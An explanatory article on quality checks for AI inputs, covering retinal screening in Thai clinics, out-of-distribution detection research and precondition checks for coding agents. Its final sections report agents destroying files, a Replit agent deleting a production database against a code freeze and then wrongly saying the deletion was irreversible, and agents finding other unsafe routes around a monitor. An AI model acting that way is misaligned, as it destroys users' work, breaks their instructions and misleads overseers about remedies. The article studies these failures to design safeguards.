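Google's deployment in Thailand is the best-known case of a quality threshold being applied under ordinary working conditions. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retina specialists, and that the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of the patients every year. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for a result. Google's system could in principle give one in less than ten minutes, and in laboratory tests it was more than 90% accurate.

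Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set standard. In the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Light in the room shrinks the pupils, so the camera captures less of the retina. These conditions help explain why the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

The trade journal Retinal Physician reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected, and attributes this range to a prospective trial of the technology at nine primary care sites in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that this trial referred 2,412 of its 7,651 patients, or 31.5%. Those referrals were for disease, low vision or ungradable images, so the share of patients referred only because of their images must have been lower. A rejection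 rate of 39% can't be typical of the whole trial unless many patients with a rejected image avoided referral, for example because a nurse took a better one.

Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at the 11 clinics over eight months. At first, the study's rules required every patient with an ungradable image to see an ophthalmologist elsewhere, which was hard on patients who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes retook a rejected image or tried to edit it so the system would accept it. An edited image might pass the check without adding any information about the eye.

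Slow internet connections added to the frustration because the system had to upload each image before analysing it. One nurse said her clinic had managed only 10 patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning. The quality check didn't cause the slow uploads, but patients experienced both problems as a single wait.

NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses began to discourage patients from joining the study because they feared that patients would spend too much time and money on a referral. Neither of the check's error rates would include this harm, because a patient who is never photographed is neither a false acceptance nor a false rejection. Yet the check's reputation for needless referrals may be part of the reason that the patient was not screened.

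The team responded by changing what happened after the system rejected an image. Beede explains that under the new rules, eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. This removed much of the harm of a false rejection without changing the threshold, but it took up some of the specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

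There were sensible reasons for the strict threshold. A false all-clear can lead to someone losing their sight, and a model trained on sharp images may well be unreliable on blurred ones. But the standard was based on the training data, while the clinics took their photographs in busy rooms with bad light. If the developers had first tested the check on a few hundred photographs from the clinics, they would have found the problem and could have trained the model on more images of that kind.

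### Why rejection rates vary so much

Rejection rates in retinal screening range from below 1% to above 40%. The table compares the Thai figure with others, including those from the German and Punjabi studies described earlier.

| Programme | Rejected | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Thai clinics | More than 20% of images | Poor light, busy nurses, strict AI threshold |
| US primary care | 42.5% of images | Medical assistants took the photographs |
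| US specialty clinics | 14.5% of images | A trained photographer took them |
| Kenyan hospitals | 11% to 20% of images, depending on the grader | No drops to widen the pupil |
| Scottish national programme | 7.6% of patients | Drops where needed |
| German study (IDx-DR) | 33% of patients | Includes missing and incomplete images |
| Punjab health centre | 7.3% of eyes by human graders, 0.6% by AI | Same eyes, different judges |

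The two US figures come from one study, reported by MDedge. Madelyn Class, a Temple University medical student who spoke about the work, considered the photographers' training a key difference between the sites. Patients at a specialty clinic may also differ from those in primary care, so training may not explain the whole gap. Training is still the most practical difference to address, because a clinic has more control over its staff's skills than over which patients it sees.

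Whether a photograph is rejected can depend as much on who or what judges it as on its quality. A developer who saw only the AI's 0.6% rejection rate in Punjab might have concluded that the clinic took excellent photographs. A low rejection rate is reassuring only if someone has checked a sample of the accepted images.

Some of the variation arises because some rates are per image and others are per patient. The rate per patient tends to be higher, even at the same clinic. If a system rejects 10% of images, and each patient has one image per eye, between 10% and 19% of patients will usually have at least one rejected image. The figure is 10% if bad images always come in pairs and 19% if the two eyes are independent, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

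Excluding some patients lowers the published rates of inadequate images. Ong’ang’o and colleagues left out patients whose eyes were too cloudy to photograph, and the Thai trial left out people who could not be photographed. The Scottish figure leaves out 578 patients for whom the programme had results from a slit lamp, a microscope for examining the eye directly. These exclusions are reasonable, but a clinic that serves everyone should expect a higher rate than the published ones.

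### The patients behind the rejected images

Patients whose images are rejected differ systematically from the others who come for screening. Looker and colleagues studied people in Scotland newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Of the 47,090 who attended screening, 3,567 had ungradable images and no slit-lamp result. They were 72 on average, about 12 years older than the people whose images graders could read. Older people tend to have smaller pupils and more cataracts, both of which make the retina harder to photograph.

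The Scottish figures don't show that the rejected patients were also sicker. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% still had ungradable images. Among those whose images were now readable, about 14% had retinopathy, compared with 19.3% of the patients who had a readable result the first time. The rejected group also had slightly better blood sugar control, which may partly explain their lower rate of retinopathy.

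The rate of retinopathy in the whole rejected group could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the patients who failed twice had it, to 38%, if all of them did. Some of the disease found at the second screening may also have developed after the first, in which case the original photograph could not have shown it.

The German study found the opposite pattern. About 23% of the patients without a result from IDx-DR had disease serious enough to refer, against 16% of those with one. The two studies differ in many ways, including how serious the disease had to be to count, and the German group without results included missing images as well as unreadable ones. But disease might sometimes cause an image to be rejected. Advanced retinopathy can cause bleeding into the clear gel that fills the eye, and the blood blocks the camera's view of the retina.

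A clinic therefore can't treat "ungradable" as a neutral result, or assume that it means either health or disease. It has to follow up its own patients with ungradable images to find out what they have. Leaving these patients out also distorts any estimate of the screening's accuracy, because the remaining patients can differ from everyone who attended. In Scotland, for example, they were younger.

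The same rejected patients are easily lost from training data. If a developer trains the disease model only on images that passed the quality check, the training data will include fewer older eyes and fewer cataracts. The model may then do worse on such patients, giving the developer a reason to make the check even stricter. Photographing some of these patients again with drops, or examining them with a slit lamp, would supply the missing labels and show which rejected images were readable.

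### Skin photographs taken at home

Some telemedicine patients photograph their own skin and send the picture to a doctor. Researchers at Stanford built a tool that checks the picture first and suggests how to improve its sharpness, zoom or lighting. In early studies, it rejected over 50% of the poor images and kept 80% of the acceptable ones. Its two error rates therefore add up to just under 70%, which is better than the 100% expected from chance but far from good.

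Acceptable pictures usually outnumber poor ones, so many of the tool's rejections will be mistaken. If 200 of every 1,000 pictures are poor, a tool with these rates would catch about 100 of them and reject 160 acceptable ones, so about three in five rejections would be wrong. That would have been intolerable in the Thai clinics, where a rejection could make a patient miss a day's work. It would matter less at home, where the patient can turn on a lamp and try again in a few seconds if the tool explains what was wrong.

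## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Graders' labels cover only the defects that someone thought to label. A check trained to recognise blurred and shadowed photographs of the retina may respond unpredictably to a chest X-ray, because its training never included one. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists chest X-rays and photographs of the outside of the eye among the images that can accidentally end up in software meant for retinal photographs. An ordinary diagnostic model may still return a probability of disease for these images.

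Developers cannot collect examples of every input that might arrive by mistake, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to make this unnecessary. The developer measures what the training data looks like, then flags any input that differs too much from it. An OOD, or "foreign", input is one drawn from a different source than the training data.

### New objects and new conditions

An input can differ from the training data by showing a new kind of object (semantic shift) or a familiar kind of object under new conditions (covariate shift). For a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a photograph of an eye disease absent from its training is an example of semantic shift, and a photograph of diabetic retinopathy taken with another hospital's camera is an example of covariate shift.

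Researchers disagree about which of these a detector should flag. *COOkeD* (2025) treats familiar objects under new conditions as acceptable, since a good classifier should handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts ink marks on skin photographs as foreign because they make the classifier less accurate. Both choices are reasonable, but a published detection rate means little unless the reader knows which one the researchers made.

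A score that reacts to anything unusual has trouble separating new kinds of object from familiar objects under changed conditions. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on a mix of both, where they should flag the new kinds and accept the familiar ones. The widely used energy score had an AUROC of 0.594, where 0.5 is chance, and the best method reached 0.801.

Researchers also distinguish "near" from "far" foreign inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), a near input is an image from the same collection as the training images that shows a disease left out of training, and a far input is a different type of scan. Far inputs are usually much easier to detect.

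### Four common scores

A typical image classifier first turns the image into a list of numbers called features, written φ(x). From these it computes a score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Developers can use these quantities to estimate how familiar an input is, without retraining the model:

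- **Highest softmax probability:** max_c p_c. A low value suggests a foreign input.
- **Energy:** −log Σ_j exp(z_j). A high value suggests a foreign input.
- **Mahalanobis distance (squared):** min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c), where μ_c is the average of the features in class c and Σ is their covariance, which records how much they vary. This is the distance to the nearest class average, with each direction scaled by its usual spread.
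- **Nearest-neighbour distance:** ‖φ(x) − φ_k‖, where φ_k is the k-th closest training example.

Suppose a model sorts retinal photographs into three classes: no disease, mild disease and severe disease. It uses two features, and the class averages lie at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. The table gives invented values for three inputs.

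| Input | Features | Class scores | Highest probability | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a healthy eye | (1, 0) | 6, 2, −3 | 0.98 | −6.0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Sharp photograph of borderline disease | (4.8, 0) | 4, 3.8, 0.2 | 0.54 | −4.6 | 5.76 | 0.6 |
| Chest X-ray | (1, 2) | 2, −2, −7 | 0.98 | −2.0 | 16.25 | 1.3 |

A check based on the highest softmax probability would flag the borderline photograph, which is fit for the task, and accept the chest X-ray. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, and each of the X-ray's scores is 4 below the healthy eye's, so the two images get the same probabilities. Energy also depends on the overall level of the scores, so it differs between them. For the X-ray, the squared Mahalanobis distance is (1/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 16.25.

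This example favours the last three scores. If the X-ray's features had also been (1, 0), all four scores would have matched the healthy eye's, and no threshold could have separated the two images.

The scaling in the Mahalanobis distance can also hide problems. A change of 2 units adds 16 along the second feature but only 1 along the first, where training images vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions and then tested detectors on photographs with ink marks. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. They found that differences in ink colour tended to lie along directions in which the features varied widely, which the method discounts.

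Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors, and most did worse when the foreign marks looked unlike the lesion. Missing these marks matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap in detection performance for several methods, but the researchers needed examples of foreign marks to find them.

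### Training with sample outliers

A developer can also show the model some foreign inputs during training. In outlier exposure, the model learns to be unsure about a collection of unrelated examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write the loss, which training tries to reduce, as

L = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α E_out[CE(f(x′), u)].

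CE is cross-entropy, which penalizes the model for giving low probability to the desired answer. The first term averages this penalty over ordinary training examples, where the desired answer is the correct label y. The second averages it over the outliers, where the desired answer is u, which gives every class the same probability. The weight α sets how much the outliers count.

In the three-class example, the outlier penalty is smallest, at log 3 (about 1.10), when the model gives each class a probability of one third. The chest X-ray's penalty is about 4.35, so training on it would push the model towards uncertainty.

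Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a small classifier for ten kinds of everyday object. It improved detection on most collections of new objects, but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from ordinary photographs. It also reduced the model's accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions. The better detection might not justify that loss for a hospital about to buy a new scanner, which could change how its images look.

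Another approach is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The model put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the outliers. They trained detectors for toxic comments and harmful chatbot replies, and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar text. The detectors accepted none of the mathematics or programming problems, but 10% to 66% of unfamiliar text that was closer to the training data. For the hardest collection, even a model trained on real examples from that collection accepted 51%. Training on sample outliers can therefore help a lot with predictable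 mistakes, but the developer still has to guess which kinds of input will arrive.

### Why a density model can prefer foreign data

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. Flagging inputs with low estimated probability can miss some that are unlike the training data, because these models sometimes give such inputs a higher likelihood than the kind of data they learned from.

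This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose every training example records 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A typical record contains about 600 heads, but the single most probable record is 1,000 heads in a row, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular record with 600 heads. Records with about 600 heads dominate the data only because there are so many possible sequences with about that many heads. A two-headed coin always produces 1,000 heads, so the density model would assign its record a higher probability than practically everything in the training data.

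Counting heads would expose the two-headed coin, but with images, someone has to choose what to measure. Li and colleagues show that different choices can give opposite answers about the same image. Another weakness is that normalizing flows, a type of density model, tend to capture correlations between nearby pixels rather than what the image shows.

The deeper difficulty is that the probability of an input being foreign depends on a ratio:

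p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar).

A density model of the training data supplies only the denominator of the ratio between foreign and familiar densities. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and +2 the same density, although a value of −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its centre moved far to the left, assigns lower density to larger values and so ranks them as more foreign. Its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible.

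The same pattern appeared in a density model of features from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The model got steadily better at detecting new kinds of object as it was deliberately made to fit its own data worse.

### Hard, unusual and foreign

Li and colleagues argue that the four scores based on a classifier also measure the wrong thing. Scores such as the highest softmax probability measure how sure the model is about which of its classes an input belongs to, so hard inputs can't be reliably told apart from foreign ones. Feature distances measure how unusual an input's features are, which can fail to match whether the input is foreign. Training a classifier to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog.

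In their experiments, models were uncertain about some familiar images and confident about some foreign ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the model is understandably uncertain. The uncertainty scores separated these photographs from new kinds of object with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The models were also confident about many pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, and the scores detected these about as well as guessing. Across 14 models and three foreign collections, a threshold on the highest softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of foreign ones.

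To test feature distances, Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Larger models often had useful features, but irrelevant ones obscured them. Picking the best features after seeing the foreign data raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one foreign dataset could make detection worse on another.

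One common remedy, adding a distance score to a confidence score, helped some models detect textures but gave no consistent benefit on other datasets. Bayesian methods and ensembles, also common remedies, measure how much several plausible versions of a model disagree. As the training data grows, those versions converge and disagree less, even though inputs unlike that data still exist. In a small test with three classes, more training data made detection worse.

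Larger models with broader training improved detection. To estimate how good detection could get, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled features from familiar and foreign images. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of new objects.

That result also suggests that the largest model's features contain most of the information needed. The detector mainly lacks examples showing which features matter. This is a good reason to collect real misdirected files from a system's logs, even if they cannot cover every kind of misdirected file. The argument is strongest for inputs similar to the training data, such as pictures of dogs given to a model trained on cats. It does not rule out detecting a chest X-ray among retinal photographs.

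### Using two scores together

If uncertainty about the answer and unfamiliarity of the input are different, a system can measure both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use a system that accepts an input only if familiarity and confidence in the answer each pass their own threshold. They report F1, a score out of 100 that balances the share of accepted inputs the model classifies correctly against the share of all familiar inputs it accepts and classifies correctly.

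On a set of images with 100 classes, adding a familiarity score called ViM to the highest softmax probability raised F1 from 57.0 to 58.9 with far inputs in the test, but only from 67.42 to 67.46 with near ones. Two scores can never do worse than one on this measure, because it picks the best thresholds in hindsight and can set the second to reject nothing. A fairer test used thresholds fixed on one foreign collection and applied to another. Two scores still did slightly better, with an F1 of 26.0 against 24.9 for the better single score.

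Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, focus on confident errors, which pass an ordinary confidence threshold unnoticed. Their detector, CANARY, removes the feature directions that vary most, since the softmax probability already reflects much of what they contain. It then measures how far the remainder lies from correctly classified training examples of the predicted class. After converting this distance and the softmax probability to percentiles, s_r and s_m, it combines them as

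S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

The weight w comes from ordinary validation data, so CANARY needs no examples unlike the training data. It matched or improved on the softmax probability's AUROC in 379 of 385 combinations of model and changed condition, and the drops in the other six were negligible. Most gains were also small. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on one of the stronger models and from 0.832 to 0.841 on a weaker one.

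The plain nearest-neighbour distance was no better than chance at finding errors on the stronger of those two models (AUROC 0.494), so an unusual input is not necessarily one that the model gets wrong. CANARY also can't detect an input whose features look typical of the wrong class, such as the dogs whose features looked like those of cats, so it doesn't answer the central objection of the 2025 critique.

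### A test with the wrong inputs in the foreign set

Testing any of these detectors requires inputs that really are unlike the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a detector on a collection of scanned documents and reported an AUROC of 0.326. A result so far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated documents unlike the training data as more familiar than documents like it.

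The test used memos as the foreign documents, but memos were in both the model's training data and the detector's record of normal data. The detector correctly treated them as familiar, and the test counted this as an error. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. With the original model, and with advertisements as the foreign class, which the model had not been trained on, the AUROC was 0.936.

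He also proposed a way to spot this mistake without retraining. If a simple classifier with access to the labels separates the foreign class almost perfectly, while detectors without labels do very badly, the class may have leaked into the training data. This test caught 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated set-ups and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones. It flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, and Balachandran judged that pair to be hard rather than contaminated.

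The flaw therefore gives little reason to distrust the standard benchmarks as a group. Developers can still easily make this mistake when they build their own tests by picking a familiar document type and labeling it foreign. Balachandran also cites earlier work that found a different fault in popular tests for ImageNet models. In some foreign sets, more than half of the images contained objects from the training classes.

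### Foreign but fit, familiar but unfit

Even a perfect detector of inputs from outside the training collections would be a poor check of whether inputs are fit for the task. *A public generalizable AI tool for automated segmentation of coronal brain tissue* describes a model that outlines tissue in photographs of brain slices. On 218 photographs from a collection it had not trained on, the model's median Dice score was 0.981, compared with 0.985 on familiar collections. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline and a reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the photographs from the new collection were clearly fit for the task, so rejecting them would have gained almost nothing.

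An input can resemble the training data and still be unfit for the task, such as a sharp chest X-ray from the usual scanner that arrives with another patient's notes. Comparing the X-ray with the training images can't reveal the mistake, but the system might catch it by checking the X-ray against the patient's record.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found a similar gap in fetal ultrasound scans. They trained some networks to recognise the body part shown and others to recognise the scanner. The scanner networks' uncertainty scores were generally better at detecting images from other hospitals and less advanced machines. But using those scores to decide which images the body-part model should skip generally gave worse results than using that model's own uncertainty. The model could often recognise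 the body part even when the scanner was unfamiliar.

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested a working hospital system for failures. The system uses a model to outline the liver in CT scans. Three readers judged its outlines on 400 in-house scans and 100 scans from 69 sites in seven countries. The model failed on 13 of the in-house scans (3%) and 5 of the outside scans (5%).

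The best detector compared the outlines drawn by five versions of the model and measured how much of their surfaces lay within 2 mm of each other. The table shows how well three of the scores separated failures from successes.

| Score | AUROC, in-house scans | AUROC, outside scans |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Agreement between outlines | 0.97 | 1.00 |

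The agreement score caught all 18 failures, using a threshold chosen in advance on other patients. The published rates imply that it also flagged about 68 acceptable outlines, so only about one flag in five was correct. Eighteen failures are too few to show that the method never misses one, because a detector that missed one failure in ten would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time.

Many of the failures involved enlarged liver lobes, large cysts or widespread tumours. A radiologist could probably still outline those livers, so the scans were fit for the task but hard for the model. The agreement score is useful for finding cases that need a person's attention, but it doesn't establish that anything is wrong with the input. Setting the threshold also required labelled examples, so Bennett and colleagues had a radiologist judge another 400 scans, 52 of which were failures.

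### What such a detector can add to a check

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is most useful as an early filter for inputs of the wrong kind. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* reports that a chest X-ray system flagged all 400 bone X-rays in a test, with few false alarms among 400 chest X-rays. On microscope slides of tissue, a method in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) had an AUROC of almost 1.00 for the foreign slides that differed most from the expected ones and about 0.94 for one collection of uterine cancer slides.

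As with the skin-photograph tool, needless rejections can outnumber useful ones. If 10 of every 10,000 images sent to a clinic's system are foreign, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would reject about 500 of them while catching at most 10 foreign ones. If the filter only has to catch obvious mistakes, such as bone X-rays, the developer can set a looser threshold and still catch most of them.

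Images that pass this filter still need a check for the particular task. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* reports that, for MRI scans of prostate cancer patients, the model's average uncertainty over a whole scan completely separated familiar scans from foreign ones. The paper suggests using that average to identify foreign scans first, then using the uncertainty in each part of a familiar scan to mark where the model's outline may be wrong. For retinal photographs, the second step could be a classifier trained on graders' labels, which can catch a blurred photograph from the usual camera.

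A detector can also monitor a system over time. For this use, Wong and colleagues recommend judging the detector by how well it detects foreign data. If a clinic replaces its camera, the share of flagged images may jump within a day. The new images may be good, but the developer then knows to have someone grade a sample before relying on the model's results.

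## Checking the state of the environment before an agent acts

Agents run commands, edit files, click on web pages or call other software, and use the results to choose their next step. Coding assistants that work inside a user's folders are the most familiar kind.

Other people and programs can change the files, databases and web pages an agent uses after it has inspected them, and the agent's own actions change them too. This makes an agent's input less stable than a misdirected chest X-ray, which stays the same while a model examines it. An input check for an agent therefore has to establish facts about the environment, and the agent has to recheck some of those facts before every step.

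### Preconditions and effects

Planning researchers have had a notation for such facts since 1971, when the Stanford Research Institute developed a planning program called STRIPS. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a later standard, keeps the same idea. A state s is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action has a set of preconditions P, a set of facts A that it makes true and a set of facts D that it makes false. The action is possible only if s contains every fact in P, and it then produces the new state

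s′ = (s − D) ∪ A.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move three files, a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, into a folder called "archive", which nobody has created. In PDDL, moving a file f from one folder to another looks like this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?f ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (in ?f ?from) (folder ?to)
                     (writable ?to) (name-free ?f ?to))
  :effect (and (in ?f ?to) (not (in ?f ?from))
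               (not (name-free ?f ?to))))
```

In this notation, a move to a missing folder cannot happen, but a real command may still run and do something else. For each precondition, the table gives a test on Linux and describes what `mv a.txt archive` does if the precondition is false.

| Precondition | Test | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The file exists | `test -f a.txt` | An error message, and nothing changes |
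| "archive" is a folder | `test -d archive` | If nothing has that name, the file is now called "archive" |
| The agent can write to the folder | `test -w archive` | An error message, and nothing changes |
| The folder has no file of that name | `test ! -e archive/a.txt` | The new file replaces the old one |

Two of these failures produce an error that the agent can read, while the other two look like success. If the folder doesn't exist, moving a.txt renames it "archive", moving b.txt overwrites that file, and moving c.txt overwrites it again. All three commands report success, but only the contents of c.txt remain.

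The check after an action tests its effects. After the first move, `test -f archive/a.txt` should succeed, and `test ! -e a.txt` should confirm that the file is no longer in its old location. Comparing checksums, which are short values computed from the file's contents, from before and after the move would also show whether the right contents arrived.

### Agents that acted on an assumed state

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, lost files in July 2025 while using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Slashdot reports that he had asked it to move his coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed and the agent allegedly carried on as if it had worked. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command gives the file the destination's name instead,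 so each file overwrote the one before it. A report in the AI Incident Database, which draws on Gupta's own analysis, adds that the agent then tried to recover the files from the folder that had never existed. Checking that the folder existed before moving the files would have prevented the loss.

In the same month, an agent from the coding service Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The database belonged to SaaStr, a business community founded by Jason Lemkin. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The missing precondition was permission, which an agent can't check by inspecting the database unless someone has recorded the freeze where the software can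 test it.

The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. A wrong belief about the environment can therefore add to the harm of the original mistake by discouraging the user from trying an available remedy.

In an undated post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe describes losing a week's work when an agent tried to delete one conflicting folder and instead removed the whole web application directory. The deletion was safe only if the command pointed at the intended folder, which the agent could have checked by printing the full path and listing its contents first.

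These accounts come mostly from the affected users and the agents' own explanations, which are weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model. They also don't show how often such losses occur.

### Testing commands and edits with ordinary code

Much of this checking needs no AI. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that inspects each shell command before the agent runs it. Althoubi sorts outcomes into success, clean failure (the action has no effect and the agent gets a signal) and silent failure (the action has the wrong effect and nothing reports an error). Moving a.txt to the missing folder is a silent failure.

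The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a public collection of examples. Althoubi made the rest by introducing four kinds of error into valid commands, with 1,986 commands for each kind: a program that isn't installed, broken syntax, a long option the tool doesn't have, and a short option it doesn't have. An option, or flag, is a setting such as `--recursive` that changes what a command does.

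The program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Its three checks contributed very differently:

| Check | How it works | Errors of that kind caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Asks the shell to parse the command without running it | 100% | None |
| Program exists | Looks for the program on the computer | 100% | None |
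| Options | Compares each option with the tool's help pages | 91.6% | 198 of 1,986 |

The syntax and program checks are exact because they test the property in question directly. The option check depends on how well a parser extracts options from help pages. The parser found no options for 8.9% of the tools, and in those cases the check let the command through. All 198 false rejections involved real options that the parser had missed.

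Some of the ambiguous options consist of a single dash followed by several letters, which can mean one option or several combined. When the program stopped checking these, false rejections fell from 10.0% to 7.0%. Detection stayed the same, but only because none of the artificial errors had this form. If an agent wrote such an option incorrectly, the program would miss the error.

The perfect scores are also partly a result of the study's design. Althoubi describes the tests that confirmed the errors as independent of the checking program, but both used the same shell parser and the same lookup for installed programs. The results therefore show that these checks are fast (about 2.5 milliseconds per command) and raise few false alarms of their own, but not what share of real agents' mistakes the program would catch. Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, whereas all 42 commands that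 Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If only one command in 50 were invalid, most of the program's flags would be mistaken.

Althoubi suggests that the exact checks block a command and that the less reliable option check only issue a warning. Even the exact checks need exceptions, because looking for an installed program can miss shortcuts the user has defined.

The command `mv a.txt archive` passes all three checks because its syntax is correct, `mv` exists and there are no options to check. Checks on a command's form can't detect a missing folder, so the agent also needs tests of the environment like those in the earlier table. Althoubi proposes adding such tests to the method, for example confirming that a path exists and is writable before a file operation.

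The second half of the study did compare actions with the current state of a file. It applied 640 edits to 224 Python files, after changes such as inserting a line above the passage to be edited. An edit meant to replace lines 40 to 52 would then replace the wrong lines. After a one-line shift, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits addressed by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in an unchanged file, because some functions shared a name.

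Edits that quoted the code to be replaced were much safer. If the quoted passage was no longer there, the edit failed and the agent could read the file again. For this protection to work, the software had to reject an edit when the quoted passage appeared more than once in the file. When it used the first of several exact matches instead, about 2% of edits went wrong without an error message.

Looser matching could still find a passage whose spacing had changed, but it sometimes found the wrong passage. It made silent mistakes in 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts. Althoubi's remedy, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and beats the next-best match by 20 percentage points. It silently misapplied one edit in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of the single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the loose method. Most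 of the refused edits could presumably succeed once the agent reread the file, though a long task might need many such retries.

### Before the task, at each step and afterwards

A check can cover the whole plan before the agent starts, or it can run before each action or after an action has taken effect. Each kind of check catches problems that the others can miss. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, uses a similar division.

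In the file-moving example, a sensible plan creates "archive" and then moves the files. Testing every precondition against the computer's current state would reject that plan, because the folder doesn't exist yet. The check has to simulate the plan, updating the state after each step. Creating the folder adds the fact that "archive" is a folder to the simulated state, which makes the moves possible. If the plan omits that step, the simulated moves fail before anything on the computer has changed.

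But simulating a plan means assuming that each command has its intended effect. In Gupta's case, the plan included a command to create the folder, and that command failed. Running `test -d archive` before the first move would have caught the failure, because it checks that the folder exists, which is both the intended effect of that command and a precondition of the move.

A check after the first move would also have prevented any loss in the example. The agent would have found no a.txt inside "archive", while the file's contents were still intact under the wrong name. If it had waited until all three moves had finished, it would have discovered the problem only after two files were gone. Checking afterwards is most useful when the action is reversible or when the agent can try it on one item first.

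Sometimes an agent's mistake is leaving out a required step. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models finished jobs and asked them to find missing safety steps, such as deleting an unencrypted copy of customer records. The best model found only 48.97% of the missing steps. Checks before each action would not detect these omissions, because there is no action to examine.

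Blocking individual bad actions may also do little to help an agent complete its task safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues describe one study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated this result, but it is a good reason to measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

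### When a fact changes after the check

Suppose the agent confirms that "archive" exists, but another program deletes the folder during the ten seconds the agent spends composing its next command. The files are still at risk even though the check was correct. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives a formal definition for systems with several agents. One agent reads a value at time r and commits its own work at time w. The work is stale if another agent wrote a different value at some time t with

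r < t < w.

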